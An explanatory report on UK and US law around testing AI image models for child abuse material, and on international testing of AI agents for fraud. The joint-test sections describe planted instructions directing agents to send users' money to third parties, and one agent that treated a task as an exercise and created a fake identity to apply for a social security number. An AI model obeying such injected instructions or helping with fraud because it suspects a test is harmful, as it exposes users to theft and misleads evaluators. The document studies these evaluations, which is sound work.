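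Developers have no general exemption that lets them test whether their own products can produce CSAM. In November 2025 the UK Home Office wrote in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were either "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes making or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts". This slightly overstates the law, because the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) refers to existing defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, though these don't cover companies that build image models.

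To test whether a developer's filter blocks abuse images, someone has to send a request that would produce an illegal image if the filter failed. The developer most needs to know about these failures, but it would be breaking the law whenever a test revealed one. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025) pointed out that even making an image inadvertently during testing could be an offence.

### Testing with substitutes

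Developers therefore report either using "proxy concepts", which are lawful stand-ins for the illegal content, or avoiding this kind of testing entirely, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child protection nonprofit Thorn.

In their own proxy experiment, they trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. None of the training pictures showed both, but with enough examples the models could generate blonde people wearing glasses. The worry is that a model could similarly combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult pornography, even if its training data contained no abuse images. In another experiment they cite, models could still generate children wearing glasses after researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of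 children.

These results show that cleaning the training data may not be enough, but not how often a particular commercial model would produce CSAM. The developer may have trained that model to refuse sexual requests involving children, whereas developers don't train models to refuse requests for glasses, so the proxy could exaggerate the risk. It could also miss a weakness that appears only with the real subject. The obvious way to check the proxy's reliability is to compare it with the real test, but that test is illegal, which is why Mai, Heine and colleagues list the reliability of proxies as an open problem.

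Developers can also search their training data for abuse images. They compare files with hashes, the digital fingerprints of images that hotlines have already identified, and use classifiers to look for images not yet identified, though classifiers make mistakes. Kale and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing even 99.9% of the abuse images would stop a model from learning to make them.

A third approach examines a model without generating any pictures. In one version, researchers feed random noise into the model and look for patterns in its internal activity that suggest someone has specialised it for abuse images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) reports an assessment of this type in which only authorised organisations held the CSAM-specialised models. The method could be very useful to a website that hosts other people's models and can't safely try them all. It is less useful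 to the developer of a general model, who needs to know whether the model would produce abuse images on request.

Companies can also ask the police for help. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to work with law enforcement "where possible" to test its models legally. But Kale and colleagues warn that police may lack the money or technical expertise to help.

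### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that assesses reports of abuse images and works to get them taken down. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse.

The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year. The UK government gives this as an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 such videos in 2024. The increase is real and alarming, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of the AI images.

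The total changed much less. The government's factsheet gives more than 15,000 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024. If the counts are comparable, the count of still images fell by about a third, from nearly 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders probably didn't make fewer images in a year when the tools improved. The IWF's analysts may have spent more of their time on videos, or offenders may have moved their images to places where analysts don't look.

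The count also depends on particular sites. In an earlier study, which AISI cites, the IWF found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in a single month, equal to 44% of the total for 2025.

By November 2025 the IWF had recorded 426 reports involving AI that year, up from 199 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material of all kinds over the full year, so AI was involved in well under 1% of them. AI's share of the material itself may differ, because one report can lead to a page with hundreds of images.

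All these figures cover only material that analysts found and recognised as both AI-generated and criminal. They leave out images that offenders made but never shared, and AI images realistic enough to pass as photographs. They also don't show how many children the images depict or which models made them. A developer therefore can't use an IWF count to check whether its own safeguards are working.

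American figures have similar problems. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-related child exploitation to the US hotline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. Offending is unlikely to have grown that quickly, so a change in what companies report probably explains much of the increase. Surveys come closer to measuring harm to children. In a Thorn survey, one in 17 American teenagers said they had been a victim of deepfake nude images.

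### AISI's map of the supply chain

In December 2025 AISI said it was mapping how AI-generated CSAM is "created, exchanged and used", to find where technical or policy measures would be most effective. It has not published the map, but the government's factsheet describes several of the steps in that process.

Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. They sell altered models to one another and share written guides. Some use the generated images to groom or blackmail children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found one webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

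Different people can intervene at each step. The developer controls the training data and the original model, and the operators of a hosting site decide which altered models to carry. Police can pursue the people who sell models or write guides. Unlike the fraud study, this work uses crime scripts for their original purpose, which was to find places to obstruct an offender.

Mapping is a sensible choice, since a score like the ones in the fraud study would be hard to produce here. Mai, Heine and colleagues note that researchers can hardly run a randomised trial to see how much a tool helps people make abuse images. But a map doesn't show which measure works best. If AISI recommended that hosting sites remove certain models, for example, it would still need to find out whether offenders stopped using them or just moved to a private channel.

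### The guidance for developers and hosting sites

AISI and Thorn published voluntary guidance, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, on 17 December 2025. According to Thorn (2025), it covers the whole life of an AI system and builds on the industry pledges of 2024.

During development, the guidance asks developers to reduce the risk that users could prompt a model to make CSAM or adapt it to do so. Kale and colleagues describe measures such as avoiding websites known to host abuse material, checking training data against hashes of known abuse material, and considering whether to remove adult pornography as well. The hardest problem is adaptation by users, because no one has a reliable way to build a model that people can retrain for any lawful purpose but not to make CSAM.

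For sites that host models for others to download or run, the guidance suggests monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. A separate checklist by Thorn tells platforms to vet models for child safety before hosting them. Many sites already ban models that can make CSAM, but Kale and colleagues say enforcement varies. Enforcement is also a big task, as one study cited by Mai, Heine and colleagues found that public platforms hosted about 35,000 model variants that could make non-consensual images of particular people.

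Once a company deploys a model to the public, it can check both the requests and the resulting images. Stability AI's principles also include a way for users to report abuse, warnings for people who ask for CSAM, and a gradual release when the risks are unknown. But the filters that do this checking must be trained on examples, which hardly anyone can lawfully hold.

AISI lists detecting CSAM in training data and in model outputs among the technical problems the guidance leaves unsolved. Without reliable detection, a developer can't be sure it has removed the material from its training data or blocked it in the model's outputs.

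### How the technology testing defence works

The UK government announced a change in the law on 12 November 2025, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now contains it in sections 111 and 112. The Act does not make testing lawful by itself. It lets ministers create a defence for testers they have authorised, which requires several steps:

1. A Secretary of State drafts regulations, consulting the Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within their powers.
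2. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers. Parliament doesn't vote on these decisions.
4. The testers work under conditions, which the Secretary of State can change. The Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to recover costs.
5. If a tester breaks the conditions, it may face a fine, provided the regulations create an offence for this.

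The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and AISI expected ministers to authorise only a few. The Home Office memorandum says ministers could also authorise people inside government, which would presumably let AISI run the tests itself.

The Act covers tests for two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, for example when a charity examines a suspicious model from a dark-web forum. The other is to find out whether a technology could be used to create such material, for example when a developer checks a general image model before release.

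AISI and the Home Office are designing the conditions with outside experts. AISI says the conditions should stop material from leaking, limit what testers do and protect researchers' wellbeing. A tester that went beyond its authorisation would presumably lose the defence and face prosecution for the original offence as well as a fine, which on its own seems a light penalty for a company that let abuse images leak.

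The bill initially let ministers authorise only tests connected with CSAM image generators. Ministers widened it in November 2025, as Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Section 112 now also lists offences involving extreme pornography (which includes realistic images of life-threatening sexual violence) and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The second addition matters because the targets of "nudifying" tools have changed. In a study of one online forum, cited by Mai, Heine and colleagues, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

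Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave ministers the power to write the regulations. In November 2026 Mai, Heine and colleagues described the defence as "not yet operational". By early December, almost 13 months after the announcement, the government had not announced any regulations or authorised testers. A developer that made an abuse image during a test would have had no more protection than before.

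Even when the defence protects testers, they will face a difficult choice about how many tests to run. If a model refuses 3,000 requests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000 for requests of that kind. But a service that received a million such requests could still produce up to 1,000 illegal images. Showing that the rate is lower takes more tests, and each failure creates another abuse image that someone must handle. Offenders also change their wording until something works, so their requests may not resemble the tester's.

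### The offence of having an image generator

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator". Press coverage often mentions this offence alongside the testing defence, but the two do different things.

| | Technology testing defence | Image-generator offence |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the Act | 111 and 112 | 72 (England and Wales), 73 (Northern Ireland), 74 (Scotland) |
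| Effect | Ministers can protect authorised testers from prosecution | People can go to prison for making, having or supplying tools made or adapted to create CSAM |
| Maximum penalty | A fine, if the regulations make it an offence to break the conditions | Five years in prison |
| Position in 2026 | In force from 29 June, but with no regulations by early December | Not in force in August |

Making or possessing an AI-generated abuse image was already illegal, but possessing a model trained to make such images was not. The new offence makes that illegal too, and it covers programs, electronic files and online services.

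The offence has its own defences, which don't depend on authorisation by a minister. A person has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what the generator was and had no reason to suspect it, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An internet company that stores a user's files is not guilty if it didn't know about the generator and removed it promptly after finding out.

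A developer accused of having an image generator might be able to defend itself by arguing that its safety tests prevent crime, but that defence doesn't cover the images the generator produced during the tests. The technology testing defence can cover both the generator and the images.

The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. Mai, Heine and colleagues read the Act's wording, "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images", as a test of intention, not capability. On that reading, a general image model would not be illegal merely because it could produce CSAM.

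This protects ordinary developers but makes some prosecutions difficult. If police find an image model on a laptop with no prompts, pictures or messages, they must still show what it was for, and showing that it can make abuse images isn't enough. Mai, Heine and colleagues found no earlier prosecutions in England and Wales or the US that would show how much evidence a court would want.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

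The defence allows companies to test but doesn't require them to. Digital Watch reported that campaigners wanted mandatory safeguards, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but called for compulsory testing. The charity has a good point, because companies with the weakest safeguards have little reason to apply for authorisation and look for evidence against themselves.

In January 2026, during the row over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, a parliamentary question asked whether the government would make the AISI and Thorn guidance mandatory. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) did not commit to doing so. He pointed out that many leading developers had signed up to the principles of earlier versions, and said "no option is off the table". On 27 January and 2 February he gave almost identical answers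 to questions about making testing a legal requirement, without providing the assessments requested.

Narayan's answers relied partly on the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to find and remove CSAM. But that duty applies to material already on a service, while testing is meant to stop a model from making it. The Act may also have a gap. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Baroness Doocey in the House of Lords citing the view of Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, that chatbots don't trigger the illegal content duties because they have no mental intent.

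Ministers have since become more openly opposed to compulsory testing in general. In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone. He was not discussing CSAM specifically, and his argument is weaker there because few companies would want to admit withdrawing a product from Britain to avoid checking whether it made child abuse images.

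A better objection to requiring every developer to test directly is that many organisations would then be making and storing abuse images, when the authorisation system is meant to keep that number small. A small company might also have no one who could do the work safely.

A proposed duty to carry out a risk assessment would avoid some of these problems. A developer could examine its training data, filters and user reports without generating anything illegal, although the assessment would have the same weaknesses as those indirect methods. A sensible compromise would be to require an assessment from every developer and send the riskiest image models to an authorised tester, though the testing can't start until ministers authorise someone to do it.

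### Testers under US law

Most of the leading developers are American, and the US has no equivalent defence. Mai, Heine and colleagues found no exemption that lets approved organisations test whether an AI system can make CSAM. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement can lawfully generate such material. Hotlines such as NCMEC can store abuse images but can't test whether AI models can make them, and developers generally can't access the images.

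US federal law is narrower than UK law on synthetic images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic images. Courts decide whether an image is obscene by considering local community standards, whether the image is patently offensive and whether it has serious value.

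In theory, that leaves some synthetic images that a tester could lawfully make, but it gives little protection in practice because testers don't know what a model will produce until they run it. The image might look like a real child whose photographs were in the training data, and software can't reliably predict whether a jury would find it obscene. Kale and colleagues treat deliberately prompting a model for CSAM as illegal in the US.

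Some states have also passed laws about the tools. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee prohibits tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota bans services that let users nudify images of identifiable people, whatever the operator intended. None of these laws creates an exemption for testers.

The UK defence will not solve this problem for American companies. It covers only offences under UK law, so a company with British authorisation could still face prosecution for running the same test in California. The company would probably need staff and computers in the UK, and it couldn't safely send the images back to its American engineers. Kale and colleagues want policymakers to create secure ways for vetted institutions to test for this capability.

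### Altered open-weight models

Testing before release examines the developer's original model, but many offenders use altered versions. For example, a developer might test an image model, find that it refuses every abusive request, and publish the weights. If someone then retrains the model on abuse images, the test result is still correct for the original but doesn't apply to the retrained version.

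AISI accepts that checks on original models alone "cannot fully prevent misuse", particularly when people run open-weight models locally. Offenders can also combine a general model with smaller add-on files. Each part may look harmless on its own, so a tester who examines them separately could miss what they do together. Compulsory tests for new models would not affect older models that people have already downloaded.

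A more useful test would measure how hard a model is to alter. An authorised tester could try to remove the safeguards and record how much work it took, and the developer could delay publishing the weights if the safeguards were easy to remove. The offences listed in section 112 include adapting a tool to make CSAM, so the regulations could allow this kind of testing. But ministers would have to decide whether testers could train a model on real abuse images. Doing so would use pictures of children who have already suffered, and could distress survivors.

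Researchers are also trying to build models that stop working properly when someone retrains them for a harmful purpose. These methods are at an early stage, and many require training on the task they are supposed to block.

Hosting sites can still limit the spread of altered models by using the methods that examine a model without generating pictures, or by checking whether an upload is a copy of a model they have already removed. This would make altered models harder to find, though some would move to private forums and messaging apps. When a hosting site or charity finds a suspicious file, an authorised tester could examine it under the first purpose in section 111, which is to investigate whether someone has adapted a tool to make abuse images. For open-weight models, examining suspicious files this way may be more useful than any test before release.

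## What institutes in other countries do about criminal misuse

Outside the UK, government AI institutes' most detailed work on fraud is part of a 2025 joint test of AI agents, in which Singapore's institute led the fraud strand. Nine of the ten members of the institutes' international network took part, all except the United States. The US institute has published guidance that mentions child sexual abuse material, but it has no team for criminal misuse.

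### American guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists CSAM and intimate images of real people made without consent among the misuses developers should manage, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The examples in its introduction do not include fraud.

The draft asks developers to measure the extra risk a model adds, reduce it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. It also suggests that sites hosting models discourage misuse in their terms of service. But its appendices apply this advice only to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a developer worried about abuse images has no worked example. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that imitating an offender realistically can itself be unethical, as when a tester generates intimate images, and this is one reason such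 an example would be hard to write. American law also has no exemption for testers who generate CSAM.

The institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published separate guidance on synthetic content in November 2024. The guidance reviews ways to label and detect AI-generated material, and to stop models from producing CSAM and intimate images.

The institute's priorities have since moved further from crime. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an order of 29 September told federal agencies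 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, including ones for chemistry and biology, cyber, and agent security, but none for fraud, impersonation or CSAM. The agent security team comes closest because it studies hijacking, in which someone takes control of another person's AI agent. A fraudster could hijack an agent to redirect a payment.

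### How the joint test worked

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cyberattacks. The researchers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they kept the models anonymous.

Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, which imitated actions such as reading a file but had no real effects. The agent wrote out its reasoning before using each tool. Human annotators and two other AI models then judged from the whole record whether the agent had behaved safely.

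Each language had 77 fraud tasks and 79 leakage tasks. In 64 of the fraud tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In the other 13, the user made a harmless request, but while carrying it out the agent came across a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a third party.

About a third of the fraud tasks came from the 2024 AgentHarm benchmark. The researchers adapted some others from chatbot tests, changing requests for advice into requests for action. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

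The institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also adapted some local details. In the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, the mobile payment service named in Kenya's tasks, with Airtel Money.

When the user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused to carry out any part of the request. When the danger came from a planted instruction, the agent passed if the instruction had no effect. It failed if it followed any part of the instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

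### What the agents did

Neither agent did well. Across all tasks and languages, the larger, closed model passed 46% of the time on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. The overall pass rate was about 35% for both fraud and leakage. In the network's previous exercise, which tested only conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that models are less safe as agents.

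The results for fraud in three of the languages show how much the scores varied:

| Language | Larger model passed | Smaller model passed | First judge disagreed with humans | Second judge disagreed with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 44% | 45% | 10% | 14% |
| Hindi | 44% | 27% | 27% | 44% |
| Kiswahili | 49% | 16% | 30% | 38% |

Each agent attempted each task once, so a pass rate based on 77 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The larger model's three scores are therefore too close to tell apart. The smaller model's drop from 45% in French to 16% in Kiswahili is too large to be chance. The smaller model's developer offers support for French but not Kiswahili, which may explain the drop.

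The larger model's 49% in Kiswahili probably overstates its safety. It refused only 25 of the 64 harmful requests but passed all 13 tasks with planted instructions. Japan's annotators passed the better agent on four of those 13 tasks in English and three in Japanese. A model is unlikely to resist every planted instruction in Kiswahili but follow most of them in English, so differences in translation or grading seem a more likely explanation.

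Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, suggested another explanation. Its annotators saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi than in English, and they suspected that the models sometimes passed the tests because they weren't capable of following the planted instructions. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

Some agents also suspected that the tasks weren't real. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. An agent may be more willing to help if it thinks it is in a simulation, so the pass rates could be too low.

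The test measured whether agents complied with harmful requests, but not how much their help would add to a criminal's abilities. It had no baseline, and a failure showed only that the agent had started to help. France's institute proposed recording how often an agent completes a harmful task and how often its tools work, which would at least show whether an agent that is willing to help can also do the task.

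### Grading across languages

The judge models were not reliable enough to replace people. The first judge disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23% to 41%. When they erred, they were usually too lenient. In one task, the judges classed a user's request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as benign. They also sometimes passed agents that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

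This leniency could lead a government that relies on a judge model to think an agent is considerably safer than annotators do. For openly harmful fraud requests in English, Japan's annotators passed the better agent 58% of the time, while a judge model passed it 75% of the time.

Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second judge's poor results are unsurprising, because its developer claims support only for English. The institutes can't fix the disagreement by making every score a little harsher, because in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the human annotators.

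Automated grading was also less reliable for the smaller model, which most needed checking. On fraud in Kiswahili, the first judge disagreed with people on 20% of the larger model's attempts and 40% of the smaller model's. The smaller model often asked for more information instead of refusing, which made its behaviour hard to classify. AISI's own fraud study also used a model as its grader, so repeating it in other languages would require much more human marking.

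Human annotators also disagreed about unclear cases. Some forced them into a pass or a failure, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Different institutes annotated different languages, so a gap in results between two languages could partly reflect stricter annotators. Three other institutes checked Singapore's English annotations, but a bilingual team grading the same tasks in both languages would give a cleaner comparison.

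In an encouraging side experiment by the Canadian team, a small filter model flagged every prompt in the fraud category as harmful before it reached the agent. The team didn't report a false-alarm rate for ordinary requests, so it's unclear whether a company could use such a filter without annoying its customers.

### Who gets to run the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of each institute in the network's three joint exercises. Kenya contributed its own fraud tasks to the third exercise, and Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three.

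This matters for fraud because scams depend on local habits, such as how people pay each other. Kenya's institute knows which scams Kenyans face, but if it can't run its own tests, it must wait for a partner before it can check a new model. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. The records don't show whether the two institutes wanted a larger role.

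India is not a member of the network, and Singapore's institute handled Hindi. The European Commission's AI Office also took part in the exercise and ran models for the cyber strand. It may play a more important role in addressing criminal misuse through the EU's code of practice, which tells developers to consider risks such as child sexual abuse material.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole network. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers evaluation in general, including how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable.

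The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller test that South Korea and Singapore ran together. The test covered data leaks during ordinary office and customer service work, not fraud, though fraudsters can use leaked customer details. Each institute ran three models through 11 scenarios ten times, making 660 runs in total.

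They replaced broad judgements with narrow questions, such as whether an email had disclosed a password-like key. Even so, the judge model and human checkers disagreed on 18% of safety scores. The best model was fully safe in 57% of Singapore's runs but 35% of Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in the setup and in the software around the models. To set a pass mark for agents, a country would first have to specify that setup in detail.

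### How strong the international evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February, gives crime more weight than most frontier frameworks do. It places AI-generated content and criminal activity first among malicious uses, and treats fraud, extortion, non-consensual intimate images and CSAM as harms that are already happening.

Its evidence that these crimes occur is strong. Executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people have sent money to impostors who sounded like relatives. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

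The evidence on how often these crimes happen is much weaker. Most of it comes from databases of reported incidents, which miss victims too embarrassed or frightened to come forward. A rise in reports could also reflect greater press interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion, sabotage or CSAM in schools are, and concludes that it is difficult to assess how much AI increases the risk overall.

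The review's section on crime covers fake content, not the kind of help with planning that AISI tested in its fraud study. Its findings on countermeasures are fairly discouraging. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed most of them. In another study, detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. Detection also does little for victims of fake sexual images, which harm them even when everyone knows the images are fake.

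### Australia's online safety regulator

Australia took part in the joint test and annotated the Mandarin results, but its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, deals with AI-generated sexual images. The Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act and has used it against "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a UK-based company whose services people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. eSafety said the three services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company faced a fine of up to A$49 million (de Silva, *Exploitative AI websites targeting Aussie kids could face $49m fine*). By 27 November it had blocked Australian users (Cyber Daily, *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access*, 2025).

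People were already using the services to abuse children, and the law let the regulator act on that evidence without a threat model or a measure of uplift. For a harm this obvious, two months of enforcement probably achieved more than a long research project would have.

But the services later came back under a new owner. They now have extra safety measures, including compulsory age checks, according to eSafety (2026). Age checks make sense where pupils are making images of their classmates, but they don't stop an adult from uploading a child's photograph.

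New codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI services to limit children's access to sexual material. Two months later, eSafety (2026) ordered another nudify service to comply with them. CADE's *Australia orders AI nudify platform to strengthen child protection measures* says the provider was based in Argentina, had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month and hadn't replied to the regulator's attempts to contact it. By late June, seven of the most-used nudify services in Australia were offline or complying with age checks, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026).

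These figures count services and visits, so they don't show how many images the action prevented. Some users may have moved to smaller sites. A company can also withdraw from Australia and continue operating elsewhere. The Australian government plans to ban nudify services altogether, but a ban would face the same difficulty with companies abroad.

The regulator also has some influence over open-weight models. eSafety (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, changed its terms so that people who upload powerful models must take steps to prevent child sexual exploitation. Action against individual websites would not reach these uploaders.

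### Institutes, regulators, police and consumer agencies

The UK and Singapore have given their AI institutes part of the work on crime. These institutes have people who can build difficult tests, and the UK's also has early access to new models. An institute can look for a danger before anyone has become a victim, but if it finds one, it has to persuade the developer or another part of government to act.

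A regulator such as eSafety can order changes even at companies that would not volunteer for a test, but it mostly deals with products that are already available. To judge whether a new image model could produce CSAM, it would need technical staff and legal protection for testing. Even then, it would have trouble reaching offenders who run altered models on their own computers.

Those offenders are a matter for the police, who can seize a computer and arrest its owner, and who know how crimes unfold. Police are less able to deal with crime on a large scale, because a single agent could contact thousands of people in several countries, and each victim might report only a small loss to a different force.

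Consumer agencies can handle some of this better because they look for patterns across complaints. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, and can seek money back for victims. But it depends on people noticing and reporting the fraud, and victims often can't tell whether the other party used AI, let alone which model.

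No single body covers the whole problem, so how well the bodies work together matters more than which one leads. Nudify services are fairly easy to regulate because their purpose is plain. Fraud is harder because the same model can run a scam and answer ordinary customer emails, and a regulator would need an institute's test results to know what to demand of the model's developer. Australia has institutions for both testing and regulation, but eSafety's powers over nudify services come from rules on sexual and other harmful content, which don't give it similar powers over a model that is good at romance scams.

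## Whether a government institute is better placed than a developer

A government institute is better placed than a developer to judge whether AI models in general could help with a crime, but the developer can more easily see whether criminals are using its own model. Neither can work out on its own how much AI adds to victims' losses, because that also takes information from police and banks.

The table compares the two on six points, with AISI as the institute because it has done the most work on crime.

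| | Developer | Institute | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how crimes are committed | Sees what offenders ask its model to do | Works with the Home Office and police | Institute |
| Sight of actual use | Sees requests and accounts on its own service | Sees little unless others share it | Developer |
| Legal power to test | Can test for fraud but can't lawfully generate CSAM | Has the same limits | Neither |
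| Access to models | Complete for its own models | Any public model, but unreleased ones only by agreement | Developer |
| Open-weight and rival models | Could test them but has little reason to | Can test them without permission | Institute |
| Incentives and power to act | Can act within hours but may lose money by doing so | Has nothing to sell but can't order a change | Neither |

The technology testing defence could eventually cover both government institutes and developers, but ministers had not authorised anyone to use it by early December 2026.

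### Police knowledge and offenders' own words

The AI Security Institute says it develops its threat models with the Home Office, national security partners and law enforcement. A developer can hire former detectives but has no routine access to police intelligence about how a particular gang recruits people or moves its money.

In practice this advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a study with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers spent four months consulting people in government, industry and law enforcement, and recommended that police intelligence assessments should "systematically inform" AI testing. The recommendation suggests that this was not already routine. AISI's fraud workshops were a step towards it, but they covered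 only three crimes.

Developers may have evidence of a crime before the police know about it. Detectives usually hear about a romance scam after the victim has paid, while a developer may have a record of the scammer using its model to draft the first message.

### What developers see on their own services

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that offered AI tools for romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a "high EQ", or emotionally intelligent, model. In one example, a user uploaded a photo of a man and asked how best to compliment him.

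Anthropic could therefore see what help the scammer wanted and what the target looked like. The request didn't show whether the scammer sent the compliment or whether the target ever paid. The figure of 10,000 counts the bot's users, so it doesn't show how many of them used Claude or how many people they robbed. Closing the operator's account would cut all of the bot's users off from Claude at once, but the operator could connect the bot to another company's model.

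The same report described North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies. They used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work. Anthropic judged that some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

This is unusually direct evidence of uplift, because a person's questions reveal a lot about what they can't do. But it is still an inference from one side of the conversation, and the scheme predates these models, so North Korea had other ways of filling the jobs. Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI let less skilled people take part, but it doesn't show how much more money the scheme earned as a result.

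OpenAI's report of October 2025 described scam operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One, apparently in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write scam material, organise schedules and manage its finances. A test like AISI's would probably miss the office work, because the misuse lifecycle has no stage for running a business with hundreds of employees.

OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, and one successful scam can cost more than many checks save. OpenAI also can't count the scams it fails to recognise, and a scammer's request for help with an affectionate message looks much like the same request from anyone else who is dating.

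Mai and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that offenders use AI to obtain remote jobs, profile victims and write phishing messages. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore relies on developers for part of what it knows about real use. AISI's 2025 agenda listed analysing usage data with developers and police as a future aim. It now analyses anonymised records, but nobody can match them to a suspect or a victim.

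The main weakness of threat intelligence reports is that the companies choose what goes into them. A developer has more reason to publish a case in which its investigators caught someone than one in which they were months late. The UK has no general requirement to report such incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

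### Why police reports rarely name the model

A victim of romance fraud can tell the police how they met the other person, what the messages said and how much money they sent. They usually can't say whether a chatbot wrote the messages, let alone which one, because text carries no reliable mark of the model that produced it. A scammer who used something like the Telegram bot might not know which model it was either.

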